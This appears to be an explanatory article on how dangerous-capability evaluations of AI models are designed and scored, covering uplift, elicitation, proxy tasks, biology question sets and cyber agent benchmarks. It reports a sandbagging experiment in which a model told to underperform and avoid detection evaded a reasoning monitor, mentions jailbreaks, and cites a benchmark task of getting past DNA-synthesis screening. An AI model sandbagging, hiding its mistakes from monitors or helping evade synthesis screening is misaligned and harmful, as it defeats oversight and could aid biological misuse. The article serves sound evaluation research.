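# Where dangerous AI capabilities are measured: question sets, tools, computers, people and laboratories

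## What is being measured, and what a test environment consists of

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model could help someone cause serious harm. The harms include biological weapons, attacks on computer networks and the manipulation of large numbers of people. The models are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers, government institutes and independent groups all run these evaluations. Companies have tied decisions to the results through published safety frameworks, which name certain capabilities in advance, along with the safeguards or further checks that must follow if a model is found to have them. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies with such frameworks.

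A measurement environment is everything around the model in a test. It may be a list of exam questions, a sealed-off computer on which the model can run commands, or a laboratory where a beginner works with a chatbot open beside the bench. The same model can look harmless in one environment and dangerous in another.

In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno frames evaluation as asking what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. Musheno compares the harmful outcome to a raised gate, and the actor's expertise, money, materials and contacts to the rungs of a ladder up to it. A model can add rungs, for instance by writing code or troubleshooting a failure, but although it can explain uranium enrichment, it cannot supply the centrifuges. The same model may therefore bring a well-equipped expert up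 to the gate and leave a novice far below it, so a test score means little until the evaluator has specified the actor. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency, recommends that developers record these details in a threat profile that covers the malicious task, the actor, how the actor would use the model, and how that use would lead to harm.

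### Capability, propensity, uplift and risk

A model's capability is what it can do when someone tries hard to get its best work out of it. Its propensity is what it tends to do when it has more than one option. Researchers have only recently tried to measure propensity on its own scale. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) offers a mathematical model of propensity and benchmarks for four propensities, including risk aversion and a readiness to give opinions on subjects outside one's knowledge. In its tests, systems with similar capabilities performed differently on tasks, and their propensities predicted the differences. *PropensityBench* (2025) uses agentic tests, in which models act in steps. Its risk domains include self-proliferation, a model's efforts to preserve or spread itself.

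For misuse, capability matters more than propensity. Musheno points out that a model can be dangerous while behaving exactly as its developers and users intended, because it may follow instructions from someone who wants to cause harm. Propensity matters mainly because a model may refuse harmful requests, but a determined user may find a way around those refusals.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to express it as a ratio:

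U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

The control arm consists of people without the model, who usually have ordinary internet access. If they average 20 points on a task and the people with the model average 50, U is 2.5. If nobody in the control arm can do the task, U is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a novel capability. They also want a third condition in which the model works alone. Without it, nobody can tell whether the person contributed anything or merely passed on the model's answer.

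The ratio is easy to read but doesn't show the absolute change in success rate. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give U = 2, although the first adds one success per hundred attempts and the second adds forty. Uplift may also differ between parts of the same threat. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports that effects on scientific accuracy often differed from effects on operational tradecraft.

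Risk, in NIST's definition, combines the probability of a harm with its magnitude. A rough expression shows how uplift fits in:

marginal risk ≈ N × (a₁s₁ − a₀s₀) × D

Here N is the number of people who might want to cause the harm, a is the share of them who try, s is the share of attempts that succeed, and D is the damage from one success. The subscript 1 marks the world with the model and 0 the world without it. The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining uplift data with similar variables, but concedes that there is no agreed method for doing so. An uplift trial estimates the gap between s₁ and s₀, usually on a harmless substitute for the real task, but does not estimate N. The model may also change a because, as NIST notes, its help could make a complex project look manageable and reduce the need for collaborators. Controls on physical materials may affect s more than the model does.

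### The six parts of an environment

NIST's draft sorts tests by the type of environment, the grading procedure, whether the model works alone or assists a person, and how the test task relates to the misuse it stands for. Breaking these characteristics down further gives six things an evaluator must decide: the task, the permitted actions, the available information, who acts, how the world responds, and how to score the result. The table describes five common kinds of setting in these terms.

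| Part | Static question set | Questions with tools | Computer environment | Human interaction | Physical laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer a fixed prompt | Answer a fixed prompt after searching or calculating | Reach a goal on a machine or network | Advise, negotiate with or persuade someone | Complete a procedure with real materials |
| Permitted actions | Text only | Calls to chosen functions, such as search or code execution | Commands, programs, network connections | Messages, sometimes with tools | Advice to someone at the bench, or control of equipment |
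| Information available | The prompt | The prompt and whatever the tools return | Files, program output, replies from other machines | Whatever the person writes or uploads | Descriptions, photographs, instrument readings |
| Who acts | Model alone | Usually the model alone | Model alone, or a person with the model | Person and model | Usually a person with the model |
| World's response | None | Tool output | Files change; programs run or crash | The person replies, misunderstands or objects | Materials react; cells grow or die |
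| Scoring | Answer key or expert rubric | Answer key or expert rubric | Goal reached or not; sometimes a rubric for the steps | Ratings, or the person's own performance | Physical measurement |

A typical computer environment is a capture-the-flag challenge, a security puzzle solved by finding a hidden string on a deliberately vulnerable system. Scoring is simple because the model either submits the string or doesn't. When a model acts in repeated steps, the evaluator is also testing its scaffold, the software that runs those steps, connects the tools and manages the model's memory, so a good model can fail because of a poor scaffold.

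Evaluators can simulate the world's response in nearly every column of the table, so it is more useful to treat simulation as a choice about that part of a test than as a separate type of environment, which is how NIST lists it. Static questions are an exception because nothing responds. A search tool can query the live web or a saved copy. A model can attack a real system with the owner's permission, or a cyber range, a simulated network where an attack takes many linked steps. In two of NIST's examples, another model plays the human user and a virtual-reality laboratory replaces the bench.

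### One task in four settings

Take a harmless piece of laboratory work. A flask of ordinary cells has stopped growing, and someone has to find out why.

A multiple-choice version of the problem describes it in a few sentences and lists four possible causes. Whoever wrote the question has already looked at the flask, decided which observations matter and narrowed down the causes. The question therefore tests only whether the model can connect a description to a cause, which is worth knowing and takes seconds to score.

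An evaluator could instead give the model a folder of growth counts, incubator logs and microscope images, with software to analyse them. The model must then search through irrelevant files for the relevant one, perhaps a log showing that the incubator ran cold the night before growth stopped. This version tests much more of the diagnostic work, but the model has only existing data and cannot ask for a fresh sample or test a remedy.

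To test a novice with a chatbot, the evaluator gives a case file to a person with no laboratory training, who may consult the model while writing a diagnosis. The model receives only the details the novice mentions. If the novice leaves out that the liquid has turned cloudy, even a model with excellent knowledge of contamination may never use that knowledge. The score measures the novice and the model together, and it can be interpreted only by comparing it with the score of a control arm.

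In a laboratory test, the novice examines a real flask and acts on the model's advice, and the outcome is whether the culture recovers. NIST's draft describes a similar test, in which novices troubleshoot a laboratory protocol with a model's help and physical measurements show whether they succeeded. A novice with the correct diagnosis can still lose the culture through clumsy technique, and one who gives up on the diagnosis and starts again with fresh cells may end with a healthy flask. Scoring by outcome gives the second novice full credit, which is right for measuring what a novice could achieve but wrong for measuring the model's diagnostic skill.

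### Elicitation and safeguards

Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts and computing budget. NIST adds fine-tuning, which means further training on new data. If the agent in the cell-culture example fails because its software cannot open the microscope images, the result does not measure its ability in biology. The Frontier Model Forum advises evaluators to distinguish between easily fixed problems like this one, limits that some adversaries could sometimes overcome, and a real lack of ability.

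How much effort is enough depends on the actor. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommends picturing a specific adversary, such as someone who has stolen a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) but lacks the computing power for serious fine-tuning, rather than one with unlimited resources. Evaluators often have less time than a real attacker would, and NIST wants them to account for this when they interpret a result. Results also become outdated as users find better prompts and build better tools after a release, sometimes within months, so the Forum suggests leaving a buffer or putting an expiry date on the finding.

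A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. Evaluators therefore test with safeguards off, disabling refusals or misuse filters to reveal the underlying capability. Some developers keep "low-refusal" versions of their models for this purpose, and may train them further in the capability of concern. The Forum reasons that even actors with few resources can currently reach the capability that refusals hide, through basic fine-tuning or through jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's refusals. Testing with safeguards on measures how well the safeguards work. NIST suggests testing both ways, and again once the model is part of a finished product.

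### Proxy tasks

Evaluators measure weapons capability with proxy tasks, which are harmless tasks that need the same skills as the harmful one, because nobody can responsibly have people build weapons as a test. NIST describes several kinds of task that differ in how closely they resemble the real one. A close match comes from essentially the same range of tasks that an attacker would face. A safe proxy changes the dangerous element and keeps the skills, as when participants make a safe biological agent with similar properties to a dangerous one. More distant tasks are single steps of a longer misuse task, tasks that experts judge to need similar abilities, and tasks that are easier than the misuse.

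How closely a test task may match the real harmful task varies by field. In cybersecurity a close match can be legitimate, since the owner of a computer system can authorise an attack on it. Close matches are often unacceptable in biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), commenting on NIST's draft, urged the agency to discourage more strongly any close-match task that involves synthesising dangerous, transmissible agents. Diagnosing a failed cell culture is a more distant task that draws on general laboratory troubleshooting, so it gives only weak evidence of the ability to make a particular weapon.

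Vaccaro and colleagues want to replace expert hunches about how far a proxy is from its target with measurement. In their example scheme, evaluators describe each task with 18 numbers (covering its complexity, the chemistry it requires, the tools it needs and so on), compute how similar the proxy is to the target, and check whether uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. The idea is sensible but remains a sketch. In the worked example, the chance that a proxy is valid is 0.88, but this is based on parameters assumed for illustration. The appendix sets the minimum correlation at 0.25, which leaves about 94% of the variation in the target unexplained, although the main text sets a stricter threshold. The validation procedure is also circular, because it requires measuring uplift on target tasks, including the most dangerous ones, which proxies were meant to avoid.

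### Ruling out and ruling in

Rule-out evidence is evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and rule-in evidence is evidence that it has one. Easy tests are good for ruling out. If a harm requires some skill and a well-elicited model plainly lacks it, the model will not get anyone past that step. For example, a model that cannot pick the cause of a failed culture from four options is unlikely to help a novice fix one. A correct answer shows only that this obstacle is gone. NIST therefore recommends starting with cheap, automated tests that might show a capability to be absent, and moving to more precise, expensive ones if the result is worrying or unclear.

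Ruling in a dangerous capability requires a task much closer to the harm. NIST's examples of fairly direct evidence include a model finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in real-world software, and novices using a model to troubleshoot protocols similar to those needed for a weapon.

Rule-out evidence fails if the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities badly or the experts chose the wrong bottleneck. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a model can fail at devising new biological threats and still help with other steps, and that an attacker may combine two models with complementary strengths. Rule-in evidence can overstate the danger, because a well-run trial gives participants a clear goal, a working laboratory and the materials, removing obstacles that a real attacker would face. Failure under these conditions should count for more than failure elsewhere, but only if the trial was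 large enough to detect success and gave people about as much time as an attacker would have. The Forum advises caution with negative results even from its most realistic class of test.

### Study designs and environments

Developers often describe their tests in other terms. The Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy of biological evaluations, published in December 2024, distinguishes three main methods. Benchmarks are repeatable sets of questions or tasks, typically automated, that can be used to compare models. In red-team exercises, testers (usually people) probe a model adversarially, adapting as they go and often simulating an attack. Controlled studies, usually randomized, compare what people achieve with the model to what others achieve with existing tools such as internet search.

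These are study designs, and they determine only some of the six parts. A benchmark may be a multiple-choice quiz or an agentic test, so the term covers everything from the static column to the computer column. A red-team exercise always has an operator, usually a person, but it examines the model's output. According to Vaccaro and colleagues, such exercises end once harmful content appears, and the reports rarely include a baseline for what the same people could have done with a search engine. A controlled study can take place on a computer or in a wet laboratory, so the term covers both the novice writing a diagnosis, whose trial produces text, and the novice at the bench, whose trial produces a living or dead culture. The methods also overlap. In the Forum's own list of published evaluations, a 2024 study of large-scale biological attacks by the research organisation RAND appears as both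 a red-team exercise and a controlled study.

The Forum's companion taxonomy separates a test's method from its objective, which may be to find a model's maximum capability, test its safeguards or measure uplift. A usable description of a test therefore needs to state its design, objective and environment. Published guidance has concentrated on the designs that are easiest to automate. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that covers only automated benchmark evaluations, with guidelines for other types to follow. The best-practice document of NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, largely leaves agentic evaluations to other publications because these evaluations raise extra questions about scaffolds, the configuration of the sealed-off test computer and the reliability of the agent's performance.

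## Writing and scoring static question sets

Nothing in a static question set responds to the model's answers, so the result depends on how well people wrote the questions and scored the answers. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), written for the research institute Epoch AI, examined the published biological evaluations of eight AI developers. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

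### From a threat to a question

Question writers first choose a step that someone planning the harm would have to complete. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) does this for biological, chemical and cyber weapons (the initials stand for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy). For biology, it divides the path to a weapon into stages, from the first idea through design, building and testing to release, and matches subject areas to the stages. For cyber, it concentrates on finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, which is often the hardest part of an attack. Once someone has packaged an exploit, much less skilled people can use it.

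The questions must measure knowledge relevant to the threat but be safe to publish. Li and colleagues therefore asked about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and two more specialists screened each biology and chemistry question for sensitive content. The team held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive and used them privately to test whether the public set was a good proxy. Two open models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the researchers removed hazardous knowledge from the models. Few proxies have been tested this directly, though the test covered only two models and one subject.

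The project cost more than $200,000, or roughly $48 for each of the 4,157 questions reported in the March 2024 version of the paper. Later papers use a smaller set. *ICCU* (2026), a paper on making models forget selected knowledge, for example, lists 1,273 biology, 1,987 cyber and 408 chemistry questions, or 3,668 in all.

Other sets draw on practitioners' own work. For TroubleshootingBench, described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), scientists with PhDs wrote out laboratory protocols they had used, changing several steps of any that came from a publication. They then described a realistic mistake and the failed result, and the model has to work out what went wrong. The set has 156 questions on 52 protocols.

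If a search engine can answer a question, a model's correct answer is poor evidence of uplift, because people in the control arm have a search engine too. Li and colleagues say that some of WMDP's biology topics consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person could readily find online. Writers can check for this by giving draft questions to capable non-specialists with a browser and a time limit, then dropping the ones they solve. They can also aim for tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. OpenAI built a 60-question set of this kind with the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. The set's troubleshooting questions have answers that only someone who has tried the procedure should know.

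Evaluators next collect expert baselines, because a score of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing what specialists would get. For the Virology Capabilities Test, the independent evaluation group SecureBio recruited 36 virologists, who had internet access and averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. This also served as a check on whether the answers were easy to find by searching, since even the specialists got most of the questions wrong.

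Developers use these baselines differently. Anthropic compares its models with the average virologist, while OpenAI uses an estimated 80th-percentile score of about 31%. On the Gryphon set, OpenAI's bar is 80%, set by taking the most common expert answer to each question. Pooled answers usually beat individual ones because people's mistakes partly cancel out, so this bar is harder to reach than the average expert's score. The groups of experts are also small. Only 12 experts set the baseline for TroubleshootingBench, and on another SecureBio test, the one specialist who beat GPT-5.5 had answered two questions in their field.

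### Choosing an answer format

Multiple choice is the cheapest format to score. For WMDP, a program reads which of the four letters the model rates as most probable, so the model has no opportunity to decline. The drawback is that guessing earns marks. Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses the rest, with a probability c of being right each time. Its score is then s = k + (1 − k)c, and solving for k gives the correction for guessing:

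corrected score = (score − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

Random guessing on a four-option test scores 25% on average. Correcting for guessing turns a score of 70% into (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 60%. The correction matters most for weak models. Li and colleagues report that Zephyr-7B, a small open model, scored 42.9% on the cyber questions, which corrects to about 24%. The formula assumes that a model either knows the answer or guesses blindly. A model that could rule out two options on every question it didn't know would guess correctly half the time on those, and its score of 70% would correct to 40%.

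In a multiple-select question, the model must mark every correct statement in a list. Each question in the Virology Capabilities Test has four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it marks all the true ones and none of the false ones. Random guessing would get a four-statement question right about 6% of the time and a ten-statement question about 0.1% of the time, so it hardly affects the score.

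All-or-nothing scoring makes moderate differences in knowledge look large. If someone judges each of n statements correctly with probability p, independently of the others, their chance of full credit is pⁿ. With six statements, p = 0.78 gives a score of about 22% and p = 0.92 gives about 61%. This is only an illustration, because real statements are not independent. Still, a model that scores nearly three times as high as the average virologist may be judging about nine statements in ten correctly, compared with about eight in ten for the virologist.

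Long-form answers come closest to how people use a chatbot, because the model has to produce the diagnosis instead of recognising it, but they take more care to score. SecureBio's World-Class Bio, a set of 96 questions on rare specialist knowledge, uses a rubric that lists points an answer must include and points it must not. Without the second list, a model could get credit by naming every possible cause. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in its troubleshooting questions by telling the model to name a single important error. When a question asks for a design and many designs would work, it uses a computer simulation of the experiment to check whether the model's design succeeds.

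Removing the answer options usually makes a test harder, but the Virology Capabilities Test is an exception. According to Ho and Berg, models scored lower on its multiple-select version than on either the single-answer or the open-ended version.

### Three question sets and what they measure

WMDP measures textbook-like knowledge of hazardous subjects. Li and colleagues consider it better for ruling out a dangerous capability than for confirming one, because a high-scoring model may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the steps of making a weapon.

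LAB-Bench covers general biology work. FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built it to find out whether models could be useful research assistants. Its questions cover scientific papers, figures, databases, DNA sequences and faulty protocols. *LABBench2*, a replacement by several of the same makers, describes the original's limits. The original used multiple choice to make grading easy, and it gave models figures directly instead of having them find the figures in papers. The new set has more than 1,900 tasks, mostly with open answers and more realistic context. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model and the kind of task.

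The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written and reviewed by virologists, on troubleshooting virology experiments. Some include images. The questions cover methods that could be used in medicine or misused, and leave out openly hazardous material. Models' scores have risen quickly. In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a talk on SecureBio's work, Cai (2025) put GPT-4o level with the median virologist. By April 2026, SecureBio had found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test. The table adds figures from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* and from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the model with the highest unadjusted score found.

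| Who took the test | Score | Reported by | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 virologists (average) | 22.1% | OpenAI, from SecureBio's preprint | Own specialties, internet access |
| o3 | 43.8% | Ho and Berg | Highest score as of June 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | Anthropic | Comparison figure in the Opus 5 card |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | Anthropic | Comparison figure in the Opus 5 card |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 52.0% | SecureBio | April 2026; content filter off, no refusals |
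| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 54% | SecureBio | June 2026; without OpenAI's Codex software |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | OpenAI | September 2026; 63.1% if refusals count as correct |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | Anthropic | Comparison figure in the Opus 5 card |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | Anthropic | July 2026; best of several versions |

The order of the top few models is uncertain. SecureBio gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%, but that margin appears to reflect variation between repeated runs of the same 322 questions. If those questions are treated as a sample of all possible virology problems, the margin is about five points either way. Comparing models on identical questions narrows it somewhat. Anthropic also reports the best of several versions, which raises its figures slightly.

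### Which sets bear on real risk

Ho and Berg argue that the Virology Capabilities Test is much more informative about biological risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP. It targets tacit knowledge that would matter for producing an animal virus, while LAB-Bench draws on published information about biology in general and WMDP often resembles a science quiz. They are particularly critical of ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench in which models must find an error inserted into a public protocol. Inserted errors may not resemble the ones people really make, and an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

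The argument about content is persuasive, but the tests also differ in other ways. OpenAI rewrote 108 ProtocolQA questions to require short written answers and gave them to 19 scientists, whose 80th-percentile score was 54%. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct. It thus fell short of biologists on the supposedly easier test, although it had far outscored virologists on the harder-looking one. Removing the answer options may explain this, or the scientists may have found these questions easier than the virologists found theirs. Either way, an evaluator who dropped ProtocolQA as irrelevant would lose one of the few remaining results that put a leading model below experts.

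More broadly, Ho and Berg argue that a poor score on these sets is reassuring but a good one is highly ambiguous. Sceptics of AI-enabled bioweapons stress the need for manual skill, gained through laboratory practice, and access to an equipped laboratory, neither of which a written test measures. Ho and Berg think the objection about manual skill is somewhat overstated, because expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They conclude that the published evaluations give no strong evidence that chatbots can enable amateurs to make bioweapons. They also think Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because the company's tests could no longer rule out the danger.

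### How question sets fail

Contamination occurs when the questions or their answers enter a model's training data, so that the model can recall them without working anything out. A contaminated model usually scores higher on published questions than on new, private ones of the same difficulty. WMDP's withheld questions could now be used for this comparison, since the public set has been online since 2024. The main defence is to keep questions private, and OpenAI has never published the Gryphon questions. But outsiders can't check the answers to questions they can't see, and Ho and Berg complain that they often had to take developers' results on trust. As a compromise, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) suggest in *STREAM (ChemBio)* publishing an example question and showing the sensitive details to an independent body.

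Saturation is easier to spot, because models of different ability get nearly the same high score. OpenAI gives a single figure, 84.8%, for both GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol in an experiment on 400 WMDP questions. People also use the word more loosely. Anthropic described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated in 2025 because a model had passed the expert average, and Ho and Berg objected that the best score was still only 43.8%. The test still separates models, with scores spread from 45% to 59%, but it has lost much of its value for ruling out danger because every recent model in the table scores far above the average virologist.

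Refusals can badly distort a score. GPT-6 Astra answered 38 of the 60 Gryphon questions correctly, or 63.3%. OpenAI also reports a score of 90%, or 54 questions, which counts refusals and evasive answers as correct. Leaving out those 16 questions would give 38 out of 44, about 86%. Only the first figure is below OpenAI's 80% bar.

Counting refusals as correct gives an upper bound on the score, which is sensible for a cautious decision but is a poor estimate of how many questions the model could answer. Dropping refused questions can skew the score, because the remaining questions may not be typical. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of SecureBio's test on dangerous human pathogens, so its high score on the rest comes from a small and probably milder set of questions. It is better to test with safeguards off, and SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training.

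A model could also give wrong answers on purpose, which counting refusals would miss. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on WMDP, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would do this unprompted.

Errors in the answer key limit how high scores can go. One sign of such errors is that strong models and independent experts agree with one another but disagree with the key. Multiple-select tests are especially vulnerable because one error in the key makes the whole item faulty. If the key is wrong for 1% of statements, about 6% of six-statement items and 10% of ten-statement items are faulty. Ho and Berg note that the virology questions are so specialised that they approach the limits of expert consensus, so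 some of the gap between 59% and 100% may reflect disputes among virologists. However, Ho and Berg doubt that errors could account for half the questions, given how carefully the writers reviewed them.

A question that no novice could have asked is the hardest flaw to detect from the scores. A virology item, like the multiple-choice version of the cell-culture problem, already contains part of the diagnosis. Evaluators can estimate how much this helps by rewriting the item's laboratory scenario as a beginner's message and measuring how far the score drops. Laurent and colleagues use a similar method for scientific figures. One version of a question supplies the figure, another supplies the whole paper, and a third requires the model to find the paper. The more direct test is to have novices answer the same questions with a model's help.

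### Why evaluators keep using them

Question sets take far less work to run than to write. Once the items and answers exist, a program can test each new version of a model within hours and repeat the test enough times to show whether a change in score is more than noise. This speed helps when evaluators have only a short time with a model. SecureBio had one week with the pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and ran four question sets alongside its longer tests and interviews.

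Static question sets are also the easiest evaluations to compare across companies, if everyone runs them the same way. Developers often run them differently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found developers reporting different variants of the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio now publishes a dashboard of results for models that nine companies released over more than three years, all tested with identical settings. A trial with human participants would be very hard to repeat on that scale.

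Developers can then save expensive tests for the models that need them. Anthropic ran only automated evaluations on Claude Opus 5, with no expert red-teaming or uplift trials, because it judged that the model's capabilities did not exceed those of Claude Mythos 5. Opus 5 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 on the virology questions, 59% to 56%, but Anthropic concluded from other evidence that Mythos 5 was still the stronger model in biology.

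## Adding tools, and measuring what they change

A model answering a static question has only its training and the prompt. Outside a test, it can often search the web, run code or operate specialist software, so a score without tools may greatly understate what a user could get from it. Evaluators therefore give the model tool access, meaning it can call outside functions during a test. They then have to work out how much of any improvement comes from the tools.

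### The loop

Take the failed cell culture again, in the version where the model gets a folder of growth counts, incubator logs and images. A run goes like this:

1. The scaffold sends the model the task and a description of each tool.
2. The model writes an action, such as a command to open the incubator log.
3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the output, or the error message, to the conversation.
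4. The model reads the longer conversation, then writes another action or submits a diagnosis.

The model only produces text. The scaffold determines which text counts as a command, how long a program may run and how much of its output goes back to the model. The run ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on time, messages or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

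Long runs can also exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by replacing earlier turns with a model-written summary once a conversation passed 130,000 tokens. If the summary leaves out a detail, the model has to find it again.

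### Four ways tools raise a score

A search engine supplies facts that the model lacks, though the control arm can often find them too. A Python interpreter does exact calculations, such as the volume of each liquid to add, which a model working only in text may get wrong. A simulator or compiler lets the model test a draft, see why it failed and correct it. A command line or a laboratory robot lets the model carry out actions that it could otherwise only describe.

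Small changes to a test can separate these effects. The evaluator can remove the search engine and paste the relevant facts into the prompt to see whether the model lacked only facts. Letting the model's code run only once, at submission, keeps the exact computation but removes the chance to correct mistakes. Removing a command line doesn't give a sensible comparison, because a model that can't send commands can't break into a computer, whatever it knows. The evaluator should compare two sets of tools instead.

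### Isolating the effect of a tool

To measure what a tool adds, the evaluator runs the same model on the same tasks, with the same prompt and budget, both with and without the tool, and repeats each run several times. If p₁(x) is the chance of solving task x with the tool and p₀(x) is the chance without it, then:

effect of the tool = average over all tasks of [p₁(x) − p₀(x)]

Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, calls this a total effect. The two prompts can't be quite identical, since one has to describe the tool. According to Zhang, such descriptions can change a model's behaviour even if it never uses what they describe, so the evaluator is testing the description as well as the tool.

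Repetition matters because a model may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a task with or without the tool. With one run each way, the tool will appear to help a quarter of the time and to hurt another quarter of the time. Counting the tasks "gained" and "lost" can therefore be misleading. With ten runs each way, the standard error of the difference on that task is still about 22 percentage points, but the standard error of the average difference over 100 such tasks is about 2 points.

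A model that chooses when to use a tool may use it on unusually hard or easy tasks, so comparing runs with and without tool use from a single set doesn't isolate the tool's effect. Zhang reviews a study by Cho and Park of agents that could retrieve reusable instructions. Agents did better in runs where they retrieved instructions than in runs where they didn't, but on the tasks where they retrieved them, they did better with the feature switched off.

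Tools also use up tokens and steps. To test whether a tool is worth having under a fixed budget, an evaluator should set the same total limit for the runs with and without the tool, and count the tool's overhead towards it. To measure what the tool adds in real use, the evaluator can allow the overhead on top of that limit. The two tests may give different answers. Zhang cites work by Hajimiri and colleagues on web-browsing agents, in which the gains from an added feature could disappear once the plain agent was allowed more steps.

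### Changing the model and the tools together

The invented figures below show the share of tasks that two models solve.

| Invented example | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30% | 45% |
| Newer model | 35% | 65% |

Suppose an evaluator tested the older model without tools last year and it scored 30%, then tested the newer model with tools this year and it scored 65%. The newer model is 5 points better than the older one without tools and 20 points better with them, so reporting the full 35-point rise as the model's improvement would overstate it. The tools add 15 points to the older model's score and 30 to the newer one's. Of the 35 points, 5 come from the newer model alone, 15 come from the tools alone, and 15 appear only when the two are combined. There is no single correct way to divide those last 15 points between the model and the tools.

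The error can also hide progress. If the evaluator had given tools only to the older model, the newer one would have appeared 10 points worse.

Published comparisons often have a similar problem. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compares agents from April 2026 with people using 2025 chatbots, who almost never solved the harder challenges in an earlier trial. Between the two studies, the models improved and agents took over work that people had done.

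Other comparisons are between two complete agent systems. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that D-CIPHER solved 19.0% of the 200 capture-the-flag challenges in NYU CTF Bench, while EnIGMA solved 13.5%. The survey attributes the 5.5-point gain to D-CIPHER's use of three agents, one to plan, one to carry out the plan and one to write the opening prompt. But comparing whole systems can't show which of their differences produced the gain.

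### A factorial study on 200 challenges

In *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks*, Merves, Conaway and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations by varying several parts of D-CIPHER in combination. This approach, called a factorial design, shows what each part contributes and whether its effect depends on the others.

Changing the operating system produced the biggest gain of any change in set-up. Agents did 9.5 percentage points better on Kali Linux, a system made for security testing, than on Ubuntu, a general-purpose one. That is a difference of 19 on 200 challenges. The Kali version came with more than 100 security tools installed. The starter environment described in *NYU CTF Bench* (2024) was an Ubuntu system with compilers, Python libraries and a few specialist programs.

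Several additions didn't help. Automatically written opening prompts and tips for each category of challenge often lowered scores in well-equipped environments. Pairing models of different strengths as planner and executor brought no meaningful benefit. These results weaken the survey's explanation, which credits three agents, including the one that writes the prompts.

The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 59% of the challenges and Gemini 3 Pro solved 52%. Both are late-2025 models, so the ranking is out of date. The 7-point gap between them is smaller than the average gain from changing the operating system, so an evaluator who tested one model on Ubuntu and the other on Kali could have reversed their order. Merves and colleagues also warn that their scores partly reflect how well each model's programming interface works with the agent's tools.

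Scores are also harder to interpret because some solutions are public. *CTFusion* (2026) added an instruction to D-CIPHER's prompts telling the model to rely only on its own reasoning, and the scores of two models fell by about a third. The drop may overstate how much the models had been recalling solutions, because the instruction ruled out "any pre-trained knowledge", which could include ordinary security expertise. Still, a search tool that finds a published solution will raise the score without showing that the model could attack an unfamiliar system.

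Evaluators have underestimated models before because they equipped them poorly. In 2024, an agent built by Palisade Research, a group that studies the capabilities of AI agents, solved 95% of InterCode-CTF, a high-school-level set that others had considered hard for language models. The agent used ordinary Linux tools, a simple prompting strategy and repeated attempts. Palisade attributed the set's reputation for difficulty to poor elicitation.

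### Biology tasks done with software

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of agent loop to test eight models on three biology tasks. The tasks were to design DNA fragments that fit together, to get past the checks that DNA-synthesis companies run on customers' orders, and to write a program for a robot that moves small amounts of liquid. The agents had a command line and Python, plus web search and specialist software on some tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times, and a program graded the output and gave partial credit.

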